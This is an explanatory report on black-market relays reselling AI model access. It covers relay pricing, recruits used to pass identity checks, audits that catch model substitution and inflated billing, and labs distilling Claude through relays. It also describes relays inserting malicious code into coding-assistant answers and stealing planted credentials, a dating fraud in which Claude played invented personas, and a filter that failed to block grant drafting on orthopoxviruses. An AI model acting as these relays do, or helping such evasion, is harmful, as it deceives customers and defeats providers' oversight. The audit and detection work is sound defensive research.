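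Matt Lenhard was surprised by how developed the market had become. Extracts from Lenhard's investigation on the links page skybrian mention price-comparison sites for relays and programmes that pay people for bringing in customers, so a buyer can easily replace a relay that closes. A relay can also replace its suppliers, since few businesses own more than one or two links in the supply chain. Qian concludes that suspending one operator leaves the accounts above it and the customers below it in place.

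### How a relay can charge a tenth of the price

Qian reports discounts of 70% to 90%, typically one yuan for tokens that officially cost a dollar, or about 14 cents at seven yuan to the dollar. IBTimes UK's *Turns Out There's a Huge Black Market for Claude AI Tokens* cites a claim on the programmers' forum Hacker News that one seller offered Claude Opus at 93% off.

| Source | Price as a share of the official one | Who gave the figure |
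|---|---|---|
| Qian | 10% to 30%, sometimes 5% | Public discussion among Chinese developers |
| Okta | 5% to 15% | One relay's own website |
| IBTimes UK | About 7% | A forum contributor |
| Komsomolskaya Pravda | As little as 10% | Participants in the Russian market |

These are advertised prices from sellers that drew attention because they were cheap. Many of the relays that Wu and colleagues tested offered no discount.

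Chinese developers explain the discount with a restaurant phrase, "one fish, three meals", meaning that the relay earns from cheap access, from cheating on what it delivers, and from customers' data. The evidence is strongest for cheap access. The relay that advertised 5% to 15% said it collects accounts holding free cloud credit and routes customers' requests through them. In July 2026 Amazon offered new cloud customers $100 of credit, and another $100 for completing certain tasks. A second relay attributed its prices to credits for start-ups, which run up to $350,000 at Google and from $25,000 to $100,000 at Anthropic. Okta saw signs of Google's cloud in an example answer on that relay's website, but did not find them when it tested the service. Okta found the sellers' explanation plausible but did not see the accounts.

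Free credit can support such prices without any other income. Suppose a relay spends $5 on an account with $100 of credit and sells all of it at a tenth of the official price. It takes in $10, twice what it spent. Shared subscriptions work in a similar way. If several customers share a $200 monthly plan and together draw use worth $2,000 at API prices, the relay pays a tenth of the API price. Qian argues that prices at 5% or 10% of the official price require income from logs as well, and 안 goes further, describing relays that sell tokens at a loss and recover the loss through data. But the invented examples above show that a very low price does not by itself prove that a relay sells its customers' conversations.

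Paying with stolen cards would make supply even cheaper. Lenhard lists this as a method of abuse, along with using a service and then asking the bank to reverse the payment. Commenters on the Hacker News thread claimed that relays use stolen cards but gave no evidence of how common this is.

Cheating can also make the advertised discount larger than what the buyer saves. Researchers have tested directly for one form of it, model substitution. Less obviously, buyers can lose the savings from caching, in which a provider stores text it has recently processed and charges much less when the customer sends it again. Qian points out that customers of a relay that keeps switching accounts pay the full rate for repeated text.

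Suppose a coding assistant sends 100,000 tokens in a request, 90,000 of them repeated, and the provider charges a tenth of the normal rate for repeated text. Bought directly, the request costs as much as 19,000 ordinary tokens. A relay that has lost the cache bills for all 100,000 at a tenth of the official price, which equals the price of 10,000 ordinary tokens, so the customer saves 47% instead of 90%. If the relay also doubled the token count, the customer would pay slightly more than the official price. Qian notes that outsiders can hardly tell deliberate inflation from the side effects of switching accounts.

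In a May study, Qian described the systematic harvesting and sale of logs as unverified, having found collections of Claude's reasoning of unclear origin on a public website. In September, Anthropic reported that the Chinese company SenseTime had bought conversations stored by relays through a data vendor. 안, who discloses working as a Korean marketing partner of MiniMax, which Anthropic also accuses in the report, treats this as the missing proof. It is evidence of one buyer and one route, from a provider with a stake in the dispute. It does not show what share of relays sell logs or what they earn from them.

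### After the blocks and identity checks

Relays were still advertising very low prices after Anthropic tightened its regional limits in September 2025 and introduced identity checks in April 2026. Qian's figures date from May and Okta's from July. The 10% in 安's October column repeats Qian's figure, so it is not evidence of later prices.

The effect of a control is hard to judge because nobody has published prices from the same relays before and after one. In the price formula, stopping more sales should raise the break-even price. If the advertised price stays steady, the new checks might have stopped few sales. Relays might also have absorbed the cost by delivering cheaper models or inflating token counts, in which case buyers paid more for what they received even though the advertised price didn't change.

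According to The Information's reporting, as 안 relays it, separate businesses now replace closed accounts within 24 hours, and others specialise in getting accounts through identity checks. Qian describes agents who travel to lower-income countries in Africa and Latin America to recruit people willing to verify their identity in person. Relays presumably pay for these services, so the checks may have raised their costs without ending the trade.

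DT Next reports that some sellers have responded by setting up shell companies in Southeast Asia, the Middle East and the United States, which sign enterprise agreements with Anthropic or Amazon. These are harder to detect than a batch of fake sign-ups, but they still give the providers a registration, an address and directors to check, even if those are fronts. Unless a shell company gets credits or a steep discount, it also pays close to the official price, so a relay it supplies could not honestly charge a tenth of that price.

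Blocks can also push people towards relays. In *Why are the tokens so cheap in China?*, a post on the discussion site LessWrong, a Chinese user describes relays as a "lifeline" after Anthropic acted against customers who disguise their location. A commenter doubts that people used to paying a tenth of the price would go back to paying in full. A lawful route open to Chinese customers would draw buyers away from relays if the user is typical, but would attract few of them if the commenter is right. One exchange is too little evidence to decide between these views. The Russian sales figures fit the user's view better, but they cover businesses, not individuals.

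There is some evidence that controls can work against distillation. Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* reports that Anthropic described stronger defences in October 2026, and that DeepSeek is reportedly struggling because American companies now hide more of their models' reasoning. American rules on rented chips tightened at about the same time, so the two effects are difficult to separate. Hiding the reasoning also does not require companies to find relays, because it withholds the most useful training material from every customer, including honest ones who would have liked to read it.

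### Who bears the harm

The people recruited for identity checks probably fare worst. The blogger aritang writes that they receive a few dollars for photographs and documents. Neither aritang nor Qian offers direct proof, and nobody has counted these recruits, but a similar trade has been documented in Cambodia and Kenya. Traders there collected iris scans for accounts with Worldcoin, a digital identity project, and sold them for under $30. Someone who sells a face scan to open a Claude account cannot control how it is used later. Qian warns that buyers could use it to open fraudulent bank accounts or make fake videos, and that the person in the scan would have to answer for them.

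Neither banning relays nor licensing resellers would directly protect these people. Requiring every reseller to check its customers' identities could make matters worse, because it would increase demand for other people's documents.

Losses from account theft are easier to document. Okta's *Signing in without actually signing in* cites an organisation that lost nearly $1 million, an AI testing organisation that lost $600,000 in credits through a stolen API key, and a software architect with a $25,000 bill. According to Gizmodo's *There’s a New Black Market Just for Stolen ChatGPT and Claude Logins*, Okta also analysed seven gigabytes of data that malware had copied from infected computers and that somebody published on Telegram in August. The data included active login sessions, which let a thief into an account without its password or a second security check. Okta's analysis shows that criminals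 trade these logins, but not how many end up in relays' pools.

Providers and cloud companies pay for the free credit, and honest newcomers may lose it if the companies end the offers in response. Okta found more than 105,000 automated sign-up attempts, from only 251 addresses, in about three years of an AI video company's logs. Some of the people behind such attempts cheat one another. One seller charged $40 for a trial account and falsely claimed that it would turn into a paid one.

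Relay customers risk getting a different model from the one they paid for and having their work leaked, and they may lose service when a provider closes the accounts the relay uses. Qian reports warnings among developers that relays could use leaked prompts for fraud and blackmail, but does not document a case.

### Where the chain might be cut

**Hosting.** The first 10,867 relays sat on 457 networks, and no hosting company had more than about 11% of them. If the largest host removed all of its relays, nearly nine in ten would remain, and the removed ones could move to new rented servers. Hosts also differ in their willingness to act. After Okta complained, Cloudflare, which shields websites from attack, put a phishing warning in front of one relay's site, but by July 16 it had declined to act on a second address the relay used. A law against unlicensed resale would strengthen such complaints,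 but hosts would still need to tell relays from lawful aggregators. A public list of registered or licensed resellers would let them do so.

**Marketplaces.** Relays have to advertise, and 안 notes they do so openly on Taobao, China's largest shopping site, and on the second-hand market Xianyu. American law has little power over either site. The Chinese authorities could press both to remove the listings, though Qian found Claude on sale on Taobao despite supposed censorship. Sellers could also move to Telegram, where many already advertise. They would lose casual buyers, but a laboratory buying in bulk would presumably still find a supplier.

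**Software.** Users have copied the main relay program's public code more than 8,000 times, so deleting the original would not remove it. Stopping the developer's updates would have more effect, because relays have to adapt continually as providers change their detection methods, and an unmaintained program would gradually stop working. But the developer could carry on elsewhere, and private users who share their own accounts would lose a lawful tool.

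**Payments.** Many relays depend on WeChat and Alipay, so stopping customers' payments would require those companies' cooperation. Customers can also pay in stablecoins, which leave a public record of transactions. According to Chainalysis, as reported by 方, investigators can use that record to follow payments to the hubs that connect relays, users and payment processors, even when sellers pass the payments through several intermediaries.

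Regulators in Europe, America and Hong Kong already have power over some of the businesses that relays use to make payments. The Economist counted about 250 providers of stablecoin cards, many of which reach Visa and Mastercard through a small number of licensed issuers. Rain, one of the largest issuers, says it is investigating the reports about its cards. If those issuers enforced identity checks on every provider they serve, relays would lose a convenient way to pay, but so would some people who use the cards to escape inflation.

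**Account supply.** Anthropic, Google and Amazon decide who receives free credit and how many people can share a subscription. They could release credit in stages or require a payment history before an account can spend much. Okta recommends passkeys, which are login credentials tied to a physical device, and has not seen them used in any sign-up fraud it tracks. But Okta sells passkey technology, and fraudsters may not use passkeys simply because few services require them. Okta accepts that passkeys will not stop a determined person from opening one account, though they should make opening thousands much more expensive.

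Of these points, account supply affects the discount most directly, since a relay that paid near the official price could undercut a lawful seller only through theft, substitution or the sale of logs. Resellers with start-up credits and shell companies would still sometimes get through. *Inside the Black Market for America's Artificial Intelligence* (Feldman, 2026) argues that Washington has the tools to go after the sellers themselves and calls their sales to China illegal. The illegality is clearest when sellers use stolen cards or false names, but even then American officials could more easily reach the card issuer in New York or the cloud company in Seattle.

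## Tests of what resellers deliver

Interviews and advertisements can suggest that relays cheat their customers. Researchers can check this by buying access from a reseller, sending the same requests to the reseller and the official API, and comparing the responses.

### Seventeen relays in 187 papers

Zhang and colleagues began their audit with the papers that two leading conferences, one on machine learning and one on language processing, had accepted in 2024. Of these papers, 2,113 had public code. In 92 of these projects the code used a commercial language model, and in 21 of the 92 it sent requests to a relay's address instead of the provider's. The researchers then searched GitHub, a code-sharing site, for other projects that used those addresses, and repeated the search with each new relay until they found no more. By December 2025 they had identified 17 relays, which appeared in 187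 papers. Peer-reviewed journals and conferences had accepted 116 of these papers.

Most of the papers' authors worked in places such as China, where the official APIs are often inaccessible. If a relay supplied the wrong model, a paper would report results for a model its authors had never tested, and neither they nor their readers would notice.

Fifteen of the 17 relays belonged to individuals whose identity the researchers could not verify. Four had closed by the time the team finished writing. A customer who discovered the problem a year later might therefore have nobody to complain to.

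The researchers tested three of the relays, labeled A, E and H. They chose these three because they were popular and open to the public, and because they sold models from all three companies in the study (OpenAI, Google and DeepSeek). They tested eight models at each relay, for 24 combinations of relay and model. The results are not direct evidence about the other 14 relays.

### Medical questions and safety scores

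On competition mathematics and advanced science questions, relay E came within 2.64 percentage points of the official APIs on average, while relay H scored 6.46 points lower and relay A 9.81 points lower. Reasoning models had the largest drops, with Gemini 2.5 Pro scoring 40 points lower on mathematics through relay A.

The largest gaps were on questions used to train American doctors. Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash answered 83.82% of them correctly through the official API and about 37% through each of the three relays. On legal questions, its score was 40 to 43 points lower through the relays. One medical question concerned a woman in labour with heavy bleeding who asks to leave a hospital that cannot handle her case. In all three runs, the official API gave the right answer and all three relays gave the same wrong one. Scores for the other two models the team tested on medicine and law fell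 far less.

The relays were probably running the real Gemini 2.5 Flash, since its answers passed an identity test at all three, but customers would still have been badly served. All three relays agreed with the official API on between 49.57% and 49.65% of the medical questions. Zhang and colleagues suspect that the relays had switched off or reduced the model's "thinking", the working it does before it answers, which costs money. The similar figures suggest a common cause, such as a shared supplier, but the researchers could not establish one.

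Zhang and colleagues also sent disguised harmful requests and had another model score the answers from 0 (harmless) to 1. For one type of disguise, Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 0.90 officially and about 0.67 through the relays, so a safety researcher who used a relay would have thought the model safer than it was. GPT-5-mini, by contrast, scored higher through relay A than officially, with 0.04 against 0.02 on a set of 100 requests and 0.05 against 0.01 on a set of 50. These increases are small, each equivalent to about two more fully harmful answers.

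### How a test identifies a model

The simplest test is to ask the model what it is, but a relay can add a hidden instruction that dictates the reply. Lin, Wan and colleagues (2026) avoided such questions for this reason in *Behavioral Consistency and Transparency Analysis on Large Language Model API Gateways*. Fingerprinting identifies a model by habits in its output that are harder to fake.

Zhang and colleagues used a fingerprinting program called LLMmap. The tester sends a fixed set of questions to many known models and stores their answers as reference points, then sends the same questions to the relay. The program measures how far the relay's answers are from each reference point and picks the nearest model as the most likely match. The relay passes if that is the model it claims to sell.

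In 11 of the 24 combinations (45.83%), the nearest model was not the one being sold. Another three (12.50%) matched the right model but at an unusually large distance. Some of the 11 failures look like cheating. Relay H charged 1.09 times the official price for GPT-4o-mini, but its answers most resembled those of Qwen2.5-7B, a small model that anyone can download. When the researchers ran the Qwen model themselves, it scored 42.93% on the science questions, against 44.61% for the official GPT-4o-mini, so a buyer who checked with those questions would have seen almost nothing wrong. The gap was wider on mathematics, where Qwen scored 3.33% and GPT-4o-mini 14.44%.

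Other failures are harder to explain as fraud. The model sold as GPT-4o-mini at relay A most resembled the larger GPT-4o, and the one sold as GPT-5-mini at relay H most resembled the larger GPT-5. A relay gains little by supplying a bigger model than the customer ordered. At relays A and E, the answers sold as GPT-5 most resembled GLM-4-9B, another small downloadable model, yet they scored only 2 to 8 points below the official GPT-5 on competition mathematics. A model that small could hardly do that, so these relays were probably running something else, perhaps a model missing from the program's references.

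Zhang and colleagues take a gap in accuracy or safety to show only that a relay's answers diverge from the official ones. They treat a result as evidence of substitution when the answers match a specific other model, and they call the mismatch between that evidence and the model the relay advertises a "deceptive model claim". None of this shows that the relay intended to deceive, since it may have bought from a supplier that cheated it.

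Lin and colleagues trained an identification program on 24 models and then tested ten commercial resellers. The program recognised 97% of the official API's GPT-5 answers as coming from GPT-5. Among the nine resellers it could test on GPT-5, the share ranged from 13% to 97%. The best reseller matched the official API's rate, so faithful resale is possible. The team also held 25-turn conversations with GPT-4o, planting facts for it to recall later. Through the official API, the model passed the recall check at turn 24 in all five runs. Through one reseller it passed only once, possibly because the reseller had dropped part of the conversation to save tokens.

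**Comparing two sets of answers.** Another kind of test checks whether two services could plausibly be running the same model, without trying to name it. *Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?* (Miao, Huang and colleagues, 2026) does this with very simple requests, such as asking the model to pick a number, letter or colour from a list. Models pick some options more often than others, and these patterns differ from one model to another.

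In an invented example, the official model picks the number 7 in 30 of 50 tries, and the relay's model picks it in 10 of 50. Two samples from the same model would differ that much only about once in ten thousand comparisons. The researchers repeat this for five prompts and combine the results with a formula that lets one large difference count even if the other four look normal. They tested 240 pairings of a claimed model and a substitute, drawn from 16 models, and detected a high share of the swaps with 250 requests to the relay per audit. In the cases they priced, an audit cost between $0.003 and $0.048.

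Zhang and colleagues set up three honest services and three that substituted a model to measure the tests' error rates. LLMmap wrongly flagged 3% of the honest cases and missed 5% of the substitutions. Model Equality Testing, which compares full answers statistically, wrongly flagged 4.67% and missed 18.67%. These rates apply to the substitutions the researchers built, and the tests would miss a closer substitute more often.

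Tests can also flag a reseller that delivers the real model. A reseller might add an instruction to every request, such as to answer politely, and Miao and colleagues found that even minor changes like this can make some models fail the test. In the study by Wu and colleagues, one service that charged the official price kept failing, but its answers referred to disabled tools, which suggests that it added a coding program's instructions to each request. The researchers could not say whether those instructions or a substituted model caused the failures.

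### Why a pass proves little about the next day

Wu and colleagues measured how results change over time. They tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 at 20 services. For each model, they used 25 questions that the official version answered correctly and cheaper models mostly missed. The method builds on *KBF* (2026), which tests a model on facts at the edge of its knowledge, including some for which it reliably gives the same wrong answer. That paper's audits of real relays found mismatches mostly in expensive proprietary models, where substituting another model saves the most money.

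In the first round, seven of the ten services that undercut the official price gave answers that differed measurably from the official ones, compared with two of the ten that charged the same or more. If price made no difference, chance would produce a gap that large about 7% of the time, so this is only suggestive evidence that cheaper relays are worse. Zhang and colleagues found no link between a relay's price and its loss of accuracy, but they tested only 24 combinations at three relays, too few to rule one out.

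The team retested 35 of the 36 service-model pairs 11 to 18 days later. Five pairs changed from failing to passing, and two from passing to failing. Some of the changes were probably noise around the threshold, but one service that charged the official price went from matching GPT-6 Astra to scoring 25 points below it. When asked about the 2025 Nobel Prize in Literature, it sometimes answered correctly and sometimes answered that the prize had not been awarded. That pattern would fit a service that had begun sending part of its traffic to an older model.

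A reseller that sends only some requests to a cheaper model is hard to catch. Wu and colleagues ran their test on real answers from official and substitute models, mixed in known proportions.

| Model sold | Substitute | Share of answers replaced | Chance that the test noticed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | Claude Haiku 4.5 | 10% | 94% |
| GPT-6 Astra | Claude Haiku 4.5 | 10% | 47% |
| GPT-6 Astra | GPT-6 Luna | 25% | 4% |
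| GPT-6 Astra | GPT-6 Luna | 50% | 78% |
| GPT-6 Astra | GPT-6 Luna | 100% | 100% |

A relay could use GPT-6 Luna, a cheaper relative of Astra, for a quarter of its requests with little risk that this test would detect it. Detection is probably even less likely in practice, because the researchers chose their questions using answers from the same substitute models.

Sending more requests makes it easier to detect a relay that diverts only some of its traffic. In the number-picking example, a relay that diverted a quarter of its traffic would return 7 about 50% of the time instead of 60%. Fifty tries would be too few to detect the difference, but nearly 400 from each service would reveal it about four times in five.

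Extra requests do not help if the relay recognises the test and sends only the test questions to the real model. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (Cai, Shi and colleagues, 2025) examined this problem, along with partial substitution and the use of compressed versions of a model, and concluded that tests based on text alone are weak against subtle or adaptive cheating. *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (2025) proposes a test that uses ordinary-looking questions, each sent once, so that a relay cannot easily pick them out. But the tester must run a private copy of the genuine model, which nobody outside Anthropic can do with Claude.

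Zhang and colleagues report that some relays now display "model verification passed" badges on their pricing pages. Even a genuine pass would cover only the requests the tester sent that day. The researchers recommend repeating small checks daily or every few thousand requests.

### Testing the bill

A reseller can overcharge by applying the wrong price, reporting too many tokens, or making the model produce extra tokens, and each method needs a different test.

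**Price.** Lin and colleagues checked what ten resellers charged against their reported token counts multiplied by their published prices. Eight matched, and the other two overcharged by 7.6% and 62.8%. One reseller that charged exactly its listed prices still billed $10.14 for work that cost $2.27 through the official API. Seven of the ten reported no cached tokens, while the official API applied its discount for repeated text to nearly half of the input. This supports Qian's warning that relay customers lose that discount.

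**Reported tokens.** Wu and colleagues sent identical requests to relays and official APIs. For one question, the official API counted 36 input tokens, while three relays counted more than 4,400. Five of the 20 services reported between about 4,200 and 60,000 extra tokens per request for at least one model. The test could not show whether the relays added long hidden instructions to each request or invented the tokens. At the six services whose account balances the researchers could check, the charges matched the reported tokens to the cent. One of those six was also among the five that reported large extras, so its customers paid for tokens they had not sent.

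Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *The More It Says, the More You Pay*, looked for services that secretly make a model wordier. Their test sends a question once unchanged and once with a request for more detail. The request normally makes the answer much longer, but it adds much less if the service has already lengthened the answer. In trials on four open models, the test caught 85.1% of cases on average and wrongly flagged fewer than 2% of honest ones. Of the 15 real services they tested, seven showed the suspicious pattern. A positive result does not establish fraud, because their definition covers any undisclosed instruction that lengthens answers, even one meant to improve them.

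Reasoning models are harder to test because customers pay for reasoning they never see. *Token Inflation* (2026) examines three systems for auditing token counts and finds that a dishonest service could inflate its count of hidden reasoning tokens by 1,469% on average without detection. The systems fail because they check a seller's reports against other reports from the same seller. The paper concludes that accurate billing requires evidence the seller does not control.

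### Altered answers and stolen credentials

Coding assistants run commands on the customer's computer, so a relay that alters an answer can do more damage than one that supplies a weak model. For *Your Agent Is Mine*, Liu, Shou and colleagues (2026) bought access from 28 paid services on Taobao, Xianyu and independent web shops, and collected 400 free ones from public communities. One paid service and eight free ones inserted malicious code into answers. Seventeen services used or tried cloud credentials that the researchers had planted in their requests, and one took cryptocurrency from a test wallet.

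About 2% of the services inserted code, and a customer cannot tell which ones do. To avoid detection, two services behaved normally until certain conditions held. An honest relay can also pass on harm from a supplier. When the researchers set up poorly secured decoy services, other people's traffic flowed through them, including 99 credentials from 440 sessions of Codex, OpenAI's coding assistant. In 401 of those sessions, the assistant was running commands without asking its user.

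Wu and colleagues found no malicious additions in 3,332 answers to ordinary coding and setup requests. This is compatible with the result of Liu and colleagues, who bought from Chinese marketplaces and used free services. Wu and colleagues tested services that had English websites and accepted cards or PayPal. They also planted no credentials and ran none of the returned commands, so their requests were unlikely to trigger an attack that starts only under certain conditions. Four services did return requests to use tools even though the customer's software had forbidden tools, but none did so in the second round.

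Customers can protect themselves against some of this. Liu and colleagues tested a program on the customer's side that blocks any command not explicitly allowed. It works whether the fault lies with the relay or its supplier, but the program cannot stop a relay from reading a credential the customer has already sent.

### Proof from hardware

Through a process called attestation, secure hardware offers evidence that does not depend on the model's answers. Some processors can run a program in a sealed area whose memory even the computer's owner cannot read. The processor computes a code that identifies the program inside and signs it with a key the manufacturer built into the chip. A customer's software checks the signature, compares the code with that of a published program, and sends its text only if they match.

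Cai and colleagues considered attestation, which would let the company running a model prove which model it is. This would show whether a model had been substituted, fully or partly, but providers would have to adopt it. Liu and colleagues reported that, as of April 2026, no provider enforced a cryptographic check on what passes between the customer and the model.

Xie and colleagues propose sealing the reseller's forwarding program instead. In principle, the sealed program could confirm that it had connected to Anthropic's server and passed the request on unchanged, and it could hide the text from the reseller. This would require much less from providers, since the reseller could install it alone. But a relay that substitutes models or sells logs has no reason to install it, and one that hides where its access comes from would not want customers to learn its route.

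*Where Did My Tokens Go?* (Du, Feng and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that uses signed receipts to check bills. The provider signs a record of each request it accepts, and an auditor checks that the bill covers every record and counts none twice. Across five models, the system kept 94.4% to 107.4% of normal throughput and added 54 to 66 milliseconds of processing to each request. Speed is therefore not much of an obstacle, but the system works only if the provider cooperates.

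### What an inspector could check

An official with legal powers could combine these tests with records that outside researchers cannot see.

| Question | Useful evidence | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Who runs the reseller? | Company register, bank account, identity documents | Front companies |
| Where do requests go? | Contracts, server settings, the provider's account records | Undeclared accounts and suppliers |
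| Is it the model sold? | Repeated test purchases, tokens bought against tokens sold | Small shares of a similar model |
| Is the bill right? | Identical requests to the official API, the provider's invoices | Answers made longer |
| Does it alter answers? | Test purchases with planted credentials | Attacks that wait for a trigger |
| Does it copy logs? | Server inspection, planted credentials | A copy leaves no trace in answers or bills |

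A reseller is easier to audit than a provider because the provider has records of what the reseller bought. *Token Inflation* calls for evidence that the seller does not control, and Anthropic's invoice to a reseller is such evidence. A reseller that sold more Claude tokens than it bought might have reused stored answers, which is lawful if customers know, but the inspector could check that too.

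Test purchases would have to look like ordinary ones and come from accounts and network addresses that the reseller could not link to the inspector. At the top of Miao and colleagues' price range, the requests needed to test 1,000 resellers every week would cost about $2,500 a year. Following up the results would cost more. At the 5% threshold Miao and colleagues used, 1,000 honest resellers would produce about 2,600 false alarms a year. Repeating each failed test would cut that to about 130 if the errors were independent, but a reseller whose standing instructions changed the answers would fail every time. An inspector would therefore need to check the reseller's settings before penalising it.

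These checks would mostly fail to detect the copying of logs. Wu and colleagues say their tests could not measure message storage. Planted credentials expose a thief who uses them, as happened at 17 of the services Liu and colleagues studied, but a laboratory that bought the logs as training data would have no reason to use the credentials.

A licence could make copying harder by requiring resellers to use sealed forwarding. The inspector would examine the program's code once to confirm that it kept no logs, and customers' software would check on every connection that the same program was running. However, researchers have broken the type of chip this relies on by physically tampering with it, and a reseller that owns its servers has the access to try this.

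## What providers and security agencies found in their records

Providers' records are the best evidence of what people do through relays, because providers see the requests and can compare them across all their accounts. Researchers who test relays see only the answers that come back. Most of what providers have published concerns distillation, and most of it comes from Anthropic.

### The disclosures of February 2026

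OpenAI has complained since early 2025 that Chinese developers distil its models. In February 2026 it told the House Select Committee on China that accounts linked to DeepSeek employees had reached its models through third-party routers that hid where the requests came from. Google's threat researchers reported the same month that someone had sent more than 100,000 prompts designed to make Gemini write out its reasoning. Google attributed the copying attempts it had seen to private companies and researchers around the world, and did not name a Chinese laboratory.

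Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) is the fullest account and the source of the earlier figures of 16 million exchanges and 24,000 fraudulent accounts. The company attributed over 13 million of the exchanges to MiniMax, over 3.4 million to Moonshot and over 150,000 to DeepSeek, all Chinese laboratories.

Anthropic identified the laboratories from network addresses, the servers they used and the technical details attached to each request. Some of those details matched the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff, and others pointed to specific researchers at DeepSeek. In some cases, other companies had seen the same actors on their own services. Anthropic detected MiniMax's campaign while it was still running. When Anthropic released a new Claude model, MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours.

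The laboratories bought access from relays that held accounts on both Anthropic's own API and cloud platforms. One relay network ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and mixed distillation requests with those of unrelated customers. A million requests a day spread evenly across 20,000 accounts would be only 50 per account, fewer than a busy programmer's coding assistant might send. Anthropic gives the example of a prompt asking Claude to act as an expert data analyst, which looks harmless until variations of it arrive tens of thousands of times from hundreds of accounts. Anthropic did not disclose how much of the network's traffic came from ordinary customers.

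In June, Anthropic accused Alibaba in a letter, and Michael Kratsios of the White House accused Moonshot of distilling Claude Fable 5, according to CyberScoop's *Feds accuse China of ‘systematic’ distillation of U.S. AI models*.

### The American advisory

On September 8, 2026, the US agencies NSA, CISA and FBI issued joint advisory AA26-251A, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns...* They accuse DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI (Zhipu's name abroad) of extracting billions of tokens from Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok models since at least late 2024. The agencies call distillation the "critical core" of these companies' development.

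According to the agencies, the companies use several routes at once, including the providers' own APIs, cloud platforms, aggregators and relays. Their software switches to another route when a provider blocks one. The agencies write that relays help the companies get around regional limits and safeguards and make requests harder to trace, and that aggregators automatically obscure information about the user. An aggregator might do this to protect its customers' privacy while still disclosing its route. A ban on undisclosed resale would therefore not address this problem, but a licence could require the aggregator to send the provider a code for each customer.

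In some cases, the companies buy premium subscriptions in bulk without a reseller and share them among teams of developers. SecureWorld's *U.S. Agencies Call Out China's Industrial-Scale Distillation of Frontier AI Models* (2026) notes that the agencies single out StepFun for spreading sessions across a pool of employees' accounts.

The agencies want stronger identity checks, and they recommend that providers detect suspicious use, secretly alter the answers they give to suspected distillers, and share intelligence with cloud companies and aggregators. The signs of distillation include use that continues around the clock and new subscriptions that reach their limits almost at once, according to Help Net Security's *Chinese AI firms are siphoning capabilities from American models, CISA warns* (2026).

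A provider could alter its answers to a suspect account, by shortening the model's reasoning or switching to a weaker model, without telling the account holder. If the account belonged to a relay, everyone using the relay would get the weaker model. The agencies want providers to inform safety researchers and outside evaluators of such changes, but a provider cannot inform researchers who use a relay because it does not know they are using its model.

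Downgrading resellers' accounts would also complicate tests of relays. If GPT-5 answers bought from a relay fail a fingerprinting test, the relay may have substituted a cheaper model, or OpenAI may have done so to catch a distiller. If OpenAI made the switch, an inspector would find that the tokens the relay bought matched those it sold. A licensing authority would need to ask providers which resellers' accounts they had downgraded.

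### Seven laboratories and their routes to Claude

Two days after the advisory, Anthropic published *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), a broader account of misuse it had disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. The report attributes distillation campaigns to seven Chinese companies.

| Company | Exchanges attributed | Period in 2026 | Part played by resellers |
|---|---|---|---|
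| Alibaba | Over 151 million | May to July | Used pools of accounts, some of which also served other companies |
| Moonshot | Over 23 million | May to July | Used a relay network of 5,380 accounts |
| DeepSeek | Over 12.1 million | 14 days in July | Some requests passed through accounts Alibaba also used |
| Zhipu | Over 3.4 million | 17 days in June and July | None described; rotated 273 accounts |
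| Xiaomi | Over 400,000 | 20 days in March and April | Used relays with more than 1,500 accounts |
| SenseTime | Not given | Not given | Bought conversations that intermediaries had logged |
| MiniMax | Not given | Not given | Ran its own relay through a shell company |

Anthropic describes some kind of reseller in every case except Zhipu's. It says laboratories usually reach Claude through relays, so Zhipu may have used one too.

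Alibaba's campaign was the largest Anthropic had measured. Each request included a fixed instruction that made Claude write out its reasoning before answering, and Alibaba used the results to train its Qwen models. At its peak, the campaign sent nearly 3 million exchanges a day from more than 3,500 accounts, an average of up to about 860 per account. When Anthropic banned one pool of nearly 5,000 accounts, Alibaba quickly moved its traffic to another.

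Moonshot and DeepSeek also distilled Claude by passing it their own customers' requests. People who thought they were using Moonshot's Kimi model received Claude's answers, and Moonshot saved at least some of the exchanges for training. Moonshot forwarded almost 300,000 requests in ten days. DeepSeek did the same to selected customers who used outside coding tools. This was model substitution in which a more expensive model replaced a cheaper one, and it made both companies unauthorised resellers of Claude.

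Customers may not have known where their data went. Anthropic describes a user, probably linked to the Chinese military, who loaded surveillance records of one person from hundreds of cameras in Chengdu. An engineer building a system for a Chinese state-owned company exposed working passwords from several firms. DeepSeek forwarded working credentials for a Russian government database. Anthropic could see all this data but did not know whether Moonshot had told its customers where it went.

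Xiaomi answered its customers with its own models, but kept the conversations and replayed them to Claude. Many of the conversations came through model-routing services popular in the United States and Europe, and they contained personal and company data from hundreds of people. Those services could have truthfully told customers that their requests went to Xiaomi, but this would not have protected the data, because Xiaomi sent it on to Claude after receiving it.

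MiniMax's relay sells only Anthropic's and OpenAI's models and does not disclose its owner. Anthropic infers that MiniMax set it up to collect training data, although a company could also run a relay for profit. For a laboratory that uses the logs itself, L, the income from logs in the earlier price formula, is the amount the data saves it in development. Such a laboratory could sell tokens at a loss for as long as it needed the data. If resellers had to register and name their ultimate owners, MiniMax would at least have to lie to stay hidden.

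### Requests without a person behind them

Relays also hide people who use Claude for other purposes. In one of Anthropic's cases, an account opened with a randomly generated email address was a relay with more than a dozen unrelated customers, who exchanged tens of thousands of messages with Claude in a few days. One of them spent about an hour drafting a grant application for work on orthopoxviruses, the family that includes smallpox, at a state-associated laboratory. The research could help people weaken or strengthen such a virus, and Anthropic's safety filter did not block the drafting.

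A provider can review a direct customer's other requests. This account's history came mostly from unrelated users, so the provider learned about the applicant only from what the applicant typed.

A Chinese app studio ran a dating fraud using relays to obtain and rotate access to Claude. Over two weeks in April, Claude played more than 4,700 invented personas, which the studio advertised as real, in conversations with at least 25,000 people. Each exchange looked like ordinary role play and showed neither the deception nor the charges, so detecting the fraud required connecting the accounts.

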